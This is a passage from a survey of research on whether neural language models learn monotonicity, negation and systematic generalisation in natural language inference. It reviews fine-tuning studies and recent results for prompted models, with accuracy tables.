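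The one clearly negative result comes from *CURRICULUM* (Chen and Gao, 2022), which fine-tuned RoBERTa on datasets for 36 linguistic phenomena, with up to 1,000 examples per label. Monotonicity was the hardest of the 36 by their measure of difficulty, and the model's accuracy on it stayed low throughout, which they interpreted as a weakness in the model. Adding examples therefore doesn't always work, but given the successes with HELP, MoNLI and the fragments, this result can't show that models of this kind are unable to learn from them.

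### Missing data or a narrower cue

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tested the "missed connection" hypothesis, which is that BERT fails on HANS because it never learned from MultiNLI to use the grammatical knowledge it has. This hypothesis predicts that training on a few examples of one construction should also improve performance on others.

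Training on up to 1,215 additional pairs with the subject and object swapped raised BERT's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap items from 28% to 73%. BERT also improved on constructions that the new pairs didn't include, for instance from 33% to 83% on relative clauses. But it scored only 13% on passives. The missed connection hypothesis therefore explains some of BERT's failures better than others.

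The monotonicity results also support the view that BERT had not connected word relations to negation, at least in simple cases. It had learned those relations in pretraining, and about 1,000 examples were enough for it to apply them to new nouns under "not". Missing data is therefore a good explanation for BERT's original below-chance scores, which were too consistent to come from applying a rule unreliably.

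Even with the missing examples, the models didn't learn the whole polarity rule. They tended to learn simpler rules that fitted most of the new examples, such as reversing the direction of inference once for any number of negations, or accepting longer hypotheses more readily. These are also shortcuts, although they work on more sentences than the original ones. The new rules also worked better for some operators than others. After training on HELP, BERT still got only 20.0% of downward items in conditionals right, even though HELP's operators included "if", "when" and "unless".

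## Whether learned rules carry over to new combinations and longer sentences

BERT's errors under two operators, after it had trained on HELP, raise the question of how far a learned rule extends. Researchers can find out by training a model on some arrangements of operators and nouns and testing it on others built from the same parts. Such tests measure three abilities:

- Systematicity is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. A model that has learned what "no" does to nouns and what adjectives do to nouns should accept the step from "No dogs ran" to "No small dogs ran", even if it never saw "no" with an added adjective.
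- Productivity is the ability to handle sentences that are longer or more deeply nested than any in training.
- Local interpretation is the ability to treat a part the same way on its own as inside a longer sentence. A model that can handle three nested clauses should also be able to handle one.

### The systematicity debate

Fodor and Pylyshyn made systematicity a challenge to neural networks in 1988. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they observed that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Reasoning has the same property, since anyone who can infer P from "P and (Q and R)" can also infer it from "P and Q". They explained this by proposing that the mind works like a conventional computer, which builds sentences out of symbols and applies rules to their structure. Someone with the parts and rules needed to understand "John loves Mary"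 would then also have those needed for "Mary loves John".

*Systematicity redux* presents a dilemma for connectionism, the view that the mind is best modelled as a neural network. Researchers can train a network to recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John", so Fodor and McLaughlin argued in 1990 that systematicity in a network is a lucky accident, which can't explain why people are so consistently systematic. A network could also be systematic by imitating a symbol-processing computer, but then it would offer no alternative theory of the mind.

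Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument, as stated, rules out every network, including one that imitates a computer, and would apply to the brain as well. Chalmers traced the mistake to their example, a network with a single unit for each concept. Such a network has to represent "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John" by activating the same units. If a concept is instead a pattern across many units, the pattern for "John" can change with John's role in the sentence. Smolensky, Elman and Pollack had each built a network that worked this way. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, had already objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn overlooked many attempts to give networks structured representations.

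Other critics, including Aizawa and Matthews, pointed out that symbol processing doesn't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer can write rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". This seems to be the most useful reply for interpreting test results, because it means researchers can't tell from a system's type whether it will be systematic and have to test it.

Hadley proposed grades of systematicity for such tests. The weakest requires a network to recognise new sequences of familiar words, which networks clearly can do. A stronger grade requires it to recognise a word in a position where that word never appeared in training, and the strongest also requires it to interpret the new sentence correctly. Several researchers claimed to have reached the stronger grades, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether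 their models had done so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a later, mixed result from Loula, Baroni and Lake. Their networks learned to interpret simple commands and correctly handled "jump around right", although that phrase never appeared in training. But the networks did very poorly on commands that were longer, or even shorter, than those in training.

### New combinations of quantifiers and replacements

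Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues found a similar pattern in monotonicity inference in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (2020). They generated the premises from a small grammar, so they controlled exactly which combinations a model saw in training. Four of the grammar's eight quantifiers ("some", "a few", "at least three" and "more than three") are upward monotone in both arguments, and the other four ("no", "few", "at most three" and "less than three") are downward monotone in both.

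A program then made each hypothesis using one of seven types of replacement. It could swap a word for a more general or more specific one, or add or remove an adjective, a prepositional phrase, a relative clause, an adverb, a phrase with "or" or a phrase with "and". As in HELP, the labels followed from polarity. Half the labels were "entailment", so guessing would score 50%.

The researchers also translated every pair into logical formulas and ran them through Vampire, a theorem prover, whose results matched all the labels. This check would catch errors in the polarity calculation, but it can't settle the dispute about "few", because the researchers must have used the downward reading when they wrote the formulas.

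In the hardest version of the test, the models saw one quantifier with every type of replacement and one type of replacement with every quantifier:

| | One chosen type of replacement | The other six types |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen quantifier | training | training |
| The other seven quantifiers | training | test |

Training therefore covered 14 of the 56 combinations, and the test covered the other 42. A model that had learned the direction of each quantifier and the effect of each replacement could work out all 42.

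BERT scored about 75%. The other two models, an LSTM that reads a sentence word by word and a TreeLSTM that combines words according to a parse, scored close to chance. The researchers then added one upward and one downward quantifier with all seven types of replacement to the training data, and BERT's score on the remaining quantifiers rose to 100%. BERT had never seen those quantifiers with six of the seven types, so it can't have memorised the combinations. It must have treated quantifiers of the same direction alike, which is much of what the rule requires.

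But the grouping worked reliably only when the sentences had the same layout as in training. Accuracy dropped significantly for all three models when the researchers began both sentences with an adverb, as in "Slowly, some small dogs ran", even though an opening adverb doesn't affect whether the inference is valid. It also dropped when they began both sentences with a phrase such as "Near the shore", or moved the replacement to the object of the verb. The researchers concluded that the models tended to choose a label based on the beginning of the sentence pair.

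Relying on a rule about the opening words is a shortcut, and it also reflects a training gap, because the rule fits training sentences that all begin with a quantifier. More examples could fill this gap, but Yanaka and colleagues point out that the models would need training on every combination again with an adverb in front, which a model with the general rule wouldn't need.

The models did even worse when they had to combine two quantifiers. The researchers trained them on all the simple sentences and on nested sentences with some of the quantifiers, such as "Some animals that chased no dogs ran", and then tested them on nested sentences with the other quantifiers. BERT scored slightly above chance, and the other two models at or below it. Adding nested examples with more quantifiers didn't help.

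Quantifiers aren't especially hard for networks to learn. In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) describe experiments in which networks learned to judge whether a quantifier was true of a given situation. They learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", which is neither upward nor downward monotone. In a larger set, quantifiers that were closer to monotone were also easier for both LSTMs and Transformers, the type of network BERT is. All eight of Yanaka and colleagues' quantifiers are monotone, so their models probably struggled to combine quantifiers rather than to learn what each one means. Still, judging whether a sentence is true of a situation is a different task from judging whether it entails another sentence.

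### Deeper sentences

To test productivity and local interpretation, Yanaka and colleagues varied the depth of the sentences. A sentence of depth one has a single quantifier, and each further level adds a clause with another quantifier. Average length grows from about five words at depth one to about 17 at depth four. This time the training data included every combination of quantifiers at the depths it covered. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

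| Depths in training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 75.2% | 55.0% | 49.9% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.9% | 53.5% |
| 3 only | 49.6% | 49.8% | 100% | – | – |
| 4 only | 50.3% | 49.6% | 50.2% | 100% | – |
| 5 only | 49.9% | 49.1% | 50.6% | 50.9% | 100% |

BERT partly generalised to sentences one level deeper than its training data and did little better than chance two levels deeper. After training on depths one and two, its accuracy at depth three had a standard deviation of 10 points across five training runs, so some runs had learned a more general rule than others. The TreeLSTM, which is given the parse, did better at depth three, with 86.4% accuracy, and varied less. But its accuracy fell to 58.6% at depth four and 48.4% at depth five, so having the parse wasn't enough for it to generalise to those depths.

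Half the quantifiers are downward, so a model that accounted for every quantifier except one would still be wrong about half the time. A score near 50% therefore doesn't mean the model has lost track of the whole sentence.

Unreliable reasoning predicts a different pattern. Suppose a model has the rule but mishandles each quantifier with probability e, and each mistake reverses its answer. Two mistakes cancel out, so the model is right whenever it makes an even number of them. For a phrase governed by d quantifiers, this gives

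accuracy = (1 + (1 − 2e)^d) / 2.

BERT's accuracy fell sharply just beyond the depths in the training data, and when training included one more level, the fall came one level later. A fixed error rate per quantifier would produce a steadier decline. A rate of about 10% would give BERT's 75% at depth three, but it would also give 90% at depth one and 82% at depth two, where BERT scored 100%, and 70% at depth four and 66% at depth five, where BERT was much closer to chance.

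The other possible explanation for BERT's errors is limited capacity. People also get lost in deeply nested sentences, and few would follow "Some elephant no rabbit which touched a few dogs hit rushed" on first reading. If BERT had failed only on the most deeply nested sentences, limited memory might have explained its errors, as it explains people's.

The last three rows of the table make this unlikely. After training on depth five alone, BERT scored 100% at depth five and about 50% at depth one. A shortage of memory would make the long sentences harder than the short ones. BERT seems instead to have learned a procedure that works only for sentences with the layout it was trained on, perhaps one that depends on each quantifier being in a particular place. Sentence length can't have been the obstacle, but BERT may still lack the capacity for a general procedure that works through any number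 of clauses, since a procedure for one fixed depth could require less computation.

Adding ordinary training data from MultiNLI made generalisation to depth three slightly worse. BERT trained on MultiNLI together with depths one and two scored 67.8% at depth three, down from 75.2% without MultiNLI. It still scored 100% on depths one and two, and its 84.4% on MultiNLI was almost the same as with MultiNLI alone. The models tended to make mistakes when the hypothesis followed from the premise but contained a phrase the premise lacked, the kind of entailment that the lexical overlap heuristic misses.

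### When a failure counts against the learner

A model can't reasonably be faulted for a wrong answer when its training data left the right one open. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) made this a formal requirement in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They defined a simple learner that is given the structure of every sentence and the correct value at each step of the calculation, and memorises what each operator does with each input. A test is fair if this learner then gets every item right.

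The training data must therefore include each operator with every kind of input it can receive, but it need not include every phrase. In their toy example, a sentence states that one thing implies another, and the second part may be negated. Since each part can be true or false, there are eight possible sentences, but four well-chosen ones are enough for training. "Not false" has the same value as "true", so a learner trained on "implies" with one of them can apply it to the other.

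Some earlier tests do not meet this requirement. For instance, Bowman's 2013 tests withheld every example showing how a particular pair of quantifiers affects a particular relation between phrases. A model that failed those items might have had no way to learn the answer.

Geiger and colleagues then built a hard but fair test from natural logic. Each sentence had two quantifiers, chosen from "every", "not every", "some" and "no", with optional adjectives, adverbs and negation. For example, "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "No tall kid does not kick some large rock". Different nouns were always unrelated, so the test was hard because of how the operators combined, not because of what the words meant. The models trained on 500,000 pairs. To meet the fairness requirement, they also learned to label the relations between the smaller phrases inside each pair. The three labels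 were equally common, so chance accuracy was 33%.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| LSTM | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| LSTM with attention | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| Separate tree for each sentence | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| One tree joining both sentences | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| One joint tree, with a more complex way of combining phrases | 99.9% | 90.3% |

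The LSTM learned its training data almost perfectly but got only about half the test items right. The researchers blamed the architecture. Three of the four standard models compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two, whereas natural logic compares sentences phrase by phrase. The LSTM with attention can match individual words but can't combine those matches into larger phrases. The joint trees also made mistakes, even though they had the right alignment built in.

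These results don't transfer directly to BERT, which reads both sentences together and is pretrained on a large amount of text. The study tested no pretrained models, and it couldn't use pretrained word vectors because its vocabulary was artificial.

"Fair" is also meant narrowly here, because the data determine the answer only for a learner that already assumes sentences are built up in a particular way. A learner without that assumption can find other rules that fit equally well. Failing a fair test therefore shows that a model didn't learn as the simple learner does, but the data may still have allowed shortcuts. Without labels for smaller phrases, every model, including the joint trees, failed the hardest version.

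By this strict standard, Yanaka and colleagues' tests aren't fair, since their models saw labels only for whole sentences. But the training data at depths one and two showed what each quantifier does and how the directions of two quantifiers combine. A learner that worked through the sentence one clause at a time would need no other information to handle depth three. Geiger and colleagues applied a looser standard in 2020, when they called the held-out nouns in MoNLI "hard" but "fair" because the models had seen other nouns under "not".

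### Familiar logic with nonsense words

Another way to test whether a model has a general rule is to keep the logical words and replace all the others. English speakers can tell that "All Jabberwocks flug" contradicts "Some Jabberwocks don't flug" without knowing what a Jabberwock is. *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell, 2020) tested four networks on such sentences. The networks were trained on an artificial language in which words such as "all", "some" and "not" each kept a single meaning and appeared with many different nouns and verbs. Their task was to identify which of seven logical relations held between two sentences.

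On new combinations of known words, the networks averaged between 93% and 96%, which would normally count as success. Goodwin and colleagues then introduced new nouns and verbs. Networks can't know whether one new noun is more general than another, so the researchers designed three tests that don't depend on this:

- The two sentences share the same nonsense words, so the logical words alone determine the answer.
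- The network has already labelled a pair correctly, and the researchers swap the two sentences.
- The network has already labelled a pair correctly, and the researchers change one logical word, for example from "all" to "some", in a way that changes the correct label.

The networks had the most trouble with pairs in which exactly one sentence must be true, such as the two about Jabberwocks. The table gives the networks' accuracy after training on about 52,000 pairs.

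| Network | New combinations of known words (all relations) | Pairs with exactly one true sentence, same nonsense words | Pairs with exactly one true sentence, order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way recurrent network | 95.1% | 55.7% | 63.0% |
| Convolutional network | 95.4% | 73.3% | 63.4% |
| Self-attentive network | 93.1% | 23.7% | 66.9% |
| InferSent | 96.0% | 90.7% | 57.2% |

With about nine times as much training data, scores ranged from 74% to 86% on the shared-word test and from 66% to 84% on the swapped pairs. Most scores rose, but InferSent's score on the shared-word test fell from 90.7% to 85.5%. The seven relations weren't equally common in training, so some of the difficulty may come from having too few examples of some relations.

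That wouldn't explain why the scores depended so much on which nonsense words the researchers used. On the swapped pairs, the standard deviation of accuracy across sets of nonsense words was 24 to 38 points, depending on the network and the amount of training. The sets were logically identical, and the new words' vectors came from the same distribution as the initial vectors of the known words.

These errors look more like unreliable reasoning than BERT's errors on deep sentences do, because they vary with wording that should make no difference. But Goodwin and colleagues think the networks learned meanings for "all" and "some" that shift with the surrounding words, rather than a single meaning for each. On that view, the networks had many local approximations that happened to agree on familiar words, and no general rule to apply inconsistently. The test scores fit both explanations, and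 choosing between them would require looking inside the networks.

### Training networks to generalise

Goodwin and colleagues suggested that networks lack an inductive bias towards giving logical words stable meanings. Training might supply that bias without a new architecture. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, took this approach using meta-learning, which *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes as "learning to learn". They trained a standard network specifically to combine known parts in new ways. Baroni gives an example in *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, published by the Catalan research institution ICREA. A network that has learned "twice" and has just learned the new verb "to tiktok" should immediately be able to interpret "to tiktok twice".

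Lake and Baroni gave people and networks the same tasks, including learning new instructions from a few examples. Of the seven models they compared, only the meta-learned network was both as systematic and as flexible as people. The symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid, and the other networks were flexible but unsystematic. According to Devitt's press release for New York University, the meta-learned network did as well as the human participants and sometimes better, while GPT-4 had difficulty with the task.

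This is good evidence that standard networks can be systematic, but weaker evidence about natural logic, because following instructions doesn't require a model to track how operators reverse entailment. The comparison with GPT-4 is also several years old.

Larger language models might acquire a similar ability without special training. They can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, and *Whither symbols in the era of* (2025) describes this as a form of meta-learning that comes from predicting the next word. If so, the failures of networks trained only on labelled sentence pairs may not predict well how prompted models handle new combinations.

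## Prompted language models on monotonicity and negation

A prompted model learns the task from its instructions instead of from labelled sentence pairs. This affects how to interpret a failure in several ways:

- The instructions can define entailment strictly, so the model needn't rely on SNLI's looser notion. But the choice of wording can itself cause errors. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, found that LLaMA 2 scored 39% on SNLI items with one prompt and 61% with another.
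- The prompt can include solved examples, which may teach the rule or simply give away the answer.
- The model can write out its reasoning before it answers. This helps to rule out one excuse for failure, that it had too little computation available.
- The training data are usually secret and may include the test items. This makes a training gap harder to establish and a high score harder to trust.

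### The first results

In 2023, GPT-3 scored around 50% and GPT-3.5 about six points more, little better than chance, on the monotonicity part of CURRICULUM, which combines MED, the semantic fragments and 500 hand-annotated pairs. Giving the models solved examples barely helped, even with 16 for each label. An overall score near 50% doesn't mean that a model was guessing, since BERT scored similarly on MED with high accuracy on upward items and very low accuracy on downward ones.

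Basmov and colleagues sampled 100 entailments and 100 non-entailments from MED and asked each model whether the second sentence in a pair was true, false or neutral given the first. On the entailments, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored highest, at 70%, and the models other than GPT-4 scored far below 50%. On the non-entailments, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 88%, while every other model, including the June version, scored between 28% and 56%. The June version did better than the March version on entailments but worse on non-entailments, so the update seems to have changed which answer GPT-4 tended to give. Human annotators averaged about 98% across all the kinds of inference in the study.

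About three quarters of MED's entailments are in downward contexts, so a model that ignored polarity would get most of them wrong. The low scores on entailments are consistent with models ignoring polarity, but Basmov and colleagues didn't report scores for upward and downward items separately.

Clearer evidence of a shortcut came from putting the premise inside a longer sentence. "They are aware that Susan made a dress" still entails that Susan made a dress, but "They believe Susan made a dress" does not. Both kinds of opening made ChatGPT more likely to answer "entailment". When it wrote out its reasoning first, both made that answer less likely, so the bias reversed but the model still did not distinguish between the two.

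She et al. also prompted InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, with the ScoNe items on negation scope. Most prompts failed, including those that asked for step-by-step reasoning. But the model did well at completing short stories that required the same reasoning about negation. At least some of its errors therefore came from the format of the inference task.

### Direct scores since 2023

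There seem to be no published scores for the frontier models of 2025 and 2026 on MED, MoNLI or FraCaS. In the most recent direct test, Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds (2025, *In the Mood for Inference*) gave CURRICULUM's monotonicity items to Zephyr, a small open model with seven billion parameters. They either asked Zephyr for a label directly or asked it to translate the sentences into logical formulas first, with or without formulas for relevant world knowledge. They also gave the formulas to Prover9, a theorem prover.

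| Source of the answer | Entailments | Non-entailments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, label only | 58.3% | 34.8% | 93.1 |
| Zephyr, after writing formulas | 46.8% | 47.8% | 94.6 |
| Zephyr, after writing formulas and world knowledge | 47.5% | 47.2% | 94.7 |
| Prover9, from the formulas | 16.7% | 90.9% | 107.6 |
| Prover9, from the formulas and world knowledge | 50.0% | 54.6% | 104.6 |

If a model's answers are unrelated to the correct ones, its two scores should add up to about 100, however often it answers "entailment". All five sums are close to 100. Writing formulas made Zephyr answer "entailment" less often but did not make it better at telling valid inferences from invalid ones. Prover9's 90.9% isn't a real success either, because the researchers counted every failure to find a proof as a non-entailment.

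These scores are weak evidence about current frontier models, which are far larger. Success on standard NLI data doesn't settle the question either. According to Mikami and Yanaka's *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026), Madaan and colleagues argued in *Lost in Inference* (2025) that NLI benchmarks still separated stronger models from weaker ones, and found that the models' distribution of answers differed greatly from people's.

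If someone did publish a high score on MED for a current model, contamination would be a concern, since MED has been public since 2019. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) note in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* that their models may likewise have seen the review corpus behind their test during pretraining. Contamination would normally raise scores, so it doesn't explain the early failures. Researchers could also easily generate new monotonicity items, because a program can compute the labels, although a model might still recognise the generator's patterns.

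### Simple negation in recent models

Some small open models now handle simple negation well. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a claim like "John visited PlaceA" was true, false or undetermined. In the hardest version, models were given three statements, only one of which was about the same event as the claim. Qwen3-8B got 98.9% of these right and Phi-4 Mini 89.4%. But four of the seven open models tested scored below 60% when the statement and the claim described different events, where the right answer is "undetermined".

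This task is easier than a monotonicity test. The model has to compare two sentences for negation, but it never has to reverse the relation between a general word and a specific one. The sentences also contain no quantifiers such as "no one".

Doan and colleagues then tried 155 groups of four sentence pairs based on MultiNLI. In each group, one pair has no negation, one has a negation only in the first sentence, one only in the second, and one in both.

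| Model | Single pairs correct | All four pairs in a group correct | Highest group score if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2% | 54.8% | 41% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 54.8% | 18.1% | 9% |

The last column is the single-pair score raised to the fourth power, which is the share of whole groups each model would get right if its errors were independent. Both models got more whole groups right than that, so their errors were concentrated in particular groups. Random lapses in applying a negation rule would be spread more evenly. One likely cause is that the models sometimes didn't treat the two sentences as describing the same event, which would affect several pairs in a group at once.

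Models do worse when they have to produce an answer that respects a negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares the answers that open and commercial models give to prompts with and without a negation. When a model had answered the original prompt correctly, it changed its answer under negation in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. Otherwise it mostly repeated an answer that the negation had ruled out. BERT similarly kept its answers when researchers replaced "few" with "a few". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes such wrong answers in open models to a shortcut that overrides components that process the negation correctly.

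### Stable errors on Japanese particles

Mikami and Yanaka tested models on Japanese focus particles, short words with meanings such as "only", "also" and "even". These particles make it easy to build sentences that look alike but differ in meaning. *Taro-shika ko-nakatta* means "Only Taro came" and *Taro-wa ko-nakatta* means "Taro did not come". The verb is negative in both, but the sentences contradict each other. Some items also test monotonicity. For example, "Even freshmen are attending" does not entail "Even freshmen in the faculty of literature are attending".

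The dataset, FoNLI, contains several versions of each problem with different nouns and verbs but the same logic, so researchers can measure consistency as well as accuracy. In the table, agreement is the share of pairs of versions to which a model gave the same label. The last two columns cover presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "Taro might have come too" presupposes that someone else came.

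| Model | Accuracy, all items | Agreement, all items | Accuracy, presuppositions | Agreement, presuppositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.1% | 92.7% | 41.5% | 78.3% |
| LLM-jp-4-8B, instruct version | 82.9% | 96.1% | 34.0% | 91.5% |
| LLM-jp-4-8B, thinking version | 79.4% | 93.7% | 30.6% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.2% | 88.0% | 37.6% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.2% | 91.6% | 53.6% | 86.4% |

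The instruct version of LLM-jp-4-8B, a model trained mainly on Japanese, got only a third of the presupposition items right, yet it nearly always gave the same label when the words changed. It was therefore repeating the same mistake, whereas unreliable reasoning would have produced lower agreement. High agreement doesn't show competence by itself, though, since Llama-3.1-8B's answers agreed 91.6% of the time largely because it answered "yes" to most questions.

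### Changing the order or the wording

Answers that vary with irrelevant details are direct evidence of unreliability. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Not What You Meant*, using sets of logical rules written in English. They presented each problem with its rules in four orders, which did not affect the correct answer, and counted how often a model's answer changed.

| Model | Accuracy | Problems where the answer changed |
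|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.7% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 94.8% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 68.1% | 54% |
| Llama3-8B | 48.3% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 55.0% | 67% |

The first three are commercial models that Bao and colleagues class as frontier systems, and the last three are open models. The open models ran on a setting that removes random variation, so the order of the rules must have caused their answers to change. A model that guessed "yes" or "no" at random each time would change its answer on 87.5% of the problems. The open models changed their answers less often than that, but they were still far from consistently following a rule.

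o4-mini's results are the closest match to unreliable reasoning. It got about 33 of its 640 answers wrong, and on about 24 of the 160 problems its answer changed with the order. Each of those 24 includes at least one wrong answer, so on most of them o4-mini was wrong for only one of the four orders. It could evidently solve these problems but sometimes didn't. Its errors were partly systematic, though. On a related set of questions, they were mostly on problems where the right answer was "undefined" and o4-mini tended to answer "false".

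The open models also made more systematic errors. Some sets of rules contain a loop that no assignment of true and false can satisfy. If the prompt asks what holds in every consistent assignment, the answer is "yes" by default, because no such assignment exists. If it asks what holds in at least one, the answer is "no". Two open models got 23 and 25 of 30 such problems right under the first definition but only 3 and 2 of the same problems right under the second, so they had probably been answering "yes" without noticing the loop.

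These problems use negation differently from natural logic. In them, "not p" means that the rules give no way to derive p, and a new rule can cancel an earlier conclusion, whereas a valid monotonicity inference stays valid whatever else is added. The problems also don't involve replacing a word with a more general or more specific one, and they are much more complex than most monotonicity items, with chains of up to eight nested negations in the main set. A model that fails them might still correctly infer "No puppies ran" from "No dogs ran".

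Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested consistency on an even simpler task. The model reads a list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and says whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. They also wrote an equivalent version of the prompt, in which they reworded some of the statements, for example as "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffled the list.

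Much of the inconsistency was not visible from accuracy alone. GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original prompts and 72% on the equivalent ones, but it got exactly one of the two versions right for 33% of the pairs. If its answers to the two versions had been independent, the figure would have been about 41%. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original prompts fell from 93.1% to 70.9% when "in front of" and "behind" were replaced with "left" and "right", and it answered "yes" to 78% of the reworded questions although "yes" was correct for only half of them. The models' answers involved some random variation, which may account for part of the disagreement between versions, but not for such a strong preference for "yes".

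Swapping the premise and hypothesis is a more direct test of natural logic, where most valid replacements work in only one direction. In *Assessing Logical Coherence of LLMs via Fine-Grained NLI*, Larraya, Altuna and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers in both directions, using phrases that differ only slightly. The answers were often inconsistent, which the researchers took as a sign of shallow pattern matching. But models that apply a rule unreliably could equally give inconsistent answers.

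### Scale

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues, who tested GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. Larger models were at least as likely to ignore negation as smaller ones, and only training on instructions reduced the problem. Vrabcová and colleagues were more optimistic in *Negation: A Pink Elephant in the Large Language Models' Room?* (2025), where larger models sometimes handled negation better, depending on the language.

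Comparisons within one model family come closest to isolating the effect of size. In these, the larger model usually scored higher, but not with every wording. On Jiang and Zhai's original prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.4% and Qwen3.5-9B 55.6%. With "left" and "right", the scores were 86.2% and 64.2%. GPT-4.1 scored 17 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini with "in front of" but eight points lower with "left" and "right".

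Training can matter as much as size. Jiang and Zhai used reinforcement learning to reward the 9B Qwen model for correct and consistent answers. The training data contained no spatial relations of this kind, but the model's accuracy on the original "in front of" prompts rose to 81.2%, about the same as the 27B model's. Ordinary training on labelled examples had almost no effect on relations that the examples didn't cover. Even after reinforcement learning, the model remained inconsistent on long lists.

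The gap between the frontier and open models in Bao and colleagues' study is much larger, but we can't attribute it to size alone, because the two groups also differ in their training data and in how much they reason before answering.

### Written reasoning

Jiang and Zhai test written reasoning more cleanly, because they gave GPT-5.4 the same prompts at four levels of reasoning effort. These results are for "in front of" and "behind", with lists of 4 to 1,024 people.

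| Reasoning effort | Accuracy, original prompts | Accuracy, equivalent prompts | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

GPT-5.4 gave inconsistent answers to about one pair in five without written reasoning, and to almost none with it. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, so most of the original errors were performance failures caused by having to answer immediately. However, the model may not have worked through the whole list. The person at the front is never described as behind anyone, so one statement is enough to answer the question.

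The improvement also had limits. In a separate test with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort scored 94.0% on the original prompts but 65.0% on the equivalent ones. The prompt format changed too, so length may not be the only reason for the drop.

If monotonicity works the same way, results on neighbouring tasks suggest that a frontier model that reasons before answering should do well on MED, since few MED items have more than one or two operators. But a model could also reason at length from a wrong rule, and written reasoning doesn't always help smaller models. The thinking version of LLM-jp-4-8B scored 79.4% on FoNLI, below the instruct version's 82.9%, and its written reasoning often failed to identify what a sentence presupposed. DeepSeek-R1 32B is also trained to reason, yet it changed its answers when the order of the rules changed more often than any other model in Bao and colleagues'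 test.

When Bao and colleagues asked the open models to state whether each proposition was true before giving a final answer, accuracy on a set of 44 problems rose from 59% to 82% for Qwen2.5-coder, from 62% to 69% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 49% to 62% for Llama3-8B. The models could evidently solve some of the problems they got wrong when answering directly.

### Examples, instructions and output format

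Adding solved examples to the prompt has had mixed effects. On FoNLI, Mikami and Yanaka gave each model one solved example that differed from the test item only in its nouns and verbs. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 88.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 85.1% to 89.9%. But the example always had the same label as the test item, so a model could improve by copying the label. When the prompt contained three examples, one for each label, GPT-5.2 scored 84.9%, no better than without examples, and several other models did worse than before.

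Models may also learn upward rules from examples more easily than downward ones. Wang (2025), in *Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning*, gave models 20 labelled examples of an unnamed quantity and asked them to judge a new case. In one case, Alice had 9 of 16 boxes, and the model had to decide whether this was "the desired quantity". OLMo-2-32B scored 90.6% when the hidden meaning was "more than half", which is upward monotone, but 44.2%, slightly below chance, when it was "less than half", which is downward monotone.

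When Wang replaced "the desired quantity" with the actual phrase, OLMo-2 scored 92.2% and 90.2%. It could therefore apply "less than half" well when the prompt stated it, but couldn't learn it from examples. Wang suggests that downward quantifiers are harder to learn because they contain a hidden negation. This fits the view that models tend to learn simpler rules when the evidence supports more than one, although the task doesn't test entailment. The result also suggests that a prompt for a monotonicity test should explain the rule instead of relying on examples.

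Scores also depend on the answer format. Yanaka and Yamamoto gave models ten examples, without instructions, of how to find a negation's scope, which is the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is everything after "not". Qwen3-4B scored 76.0% when it had to copy out the words in the scope, 69.8% when it had to put them in brackets, 32.6% when it had to give only the last one, and zero when it had to mark each word in the sentence with a 0 or a 1. A model that can copy out the right words must have the information needed to name the last one, so the lower scores partly reflect difficulty with the format. Working out polarity requires identifying scope, so a monotonicity test with an awkward answer format could underestimate a model's ability.

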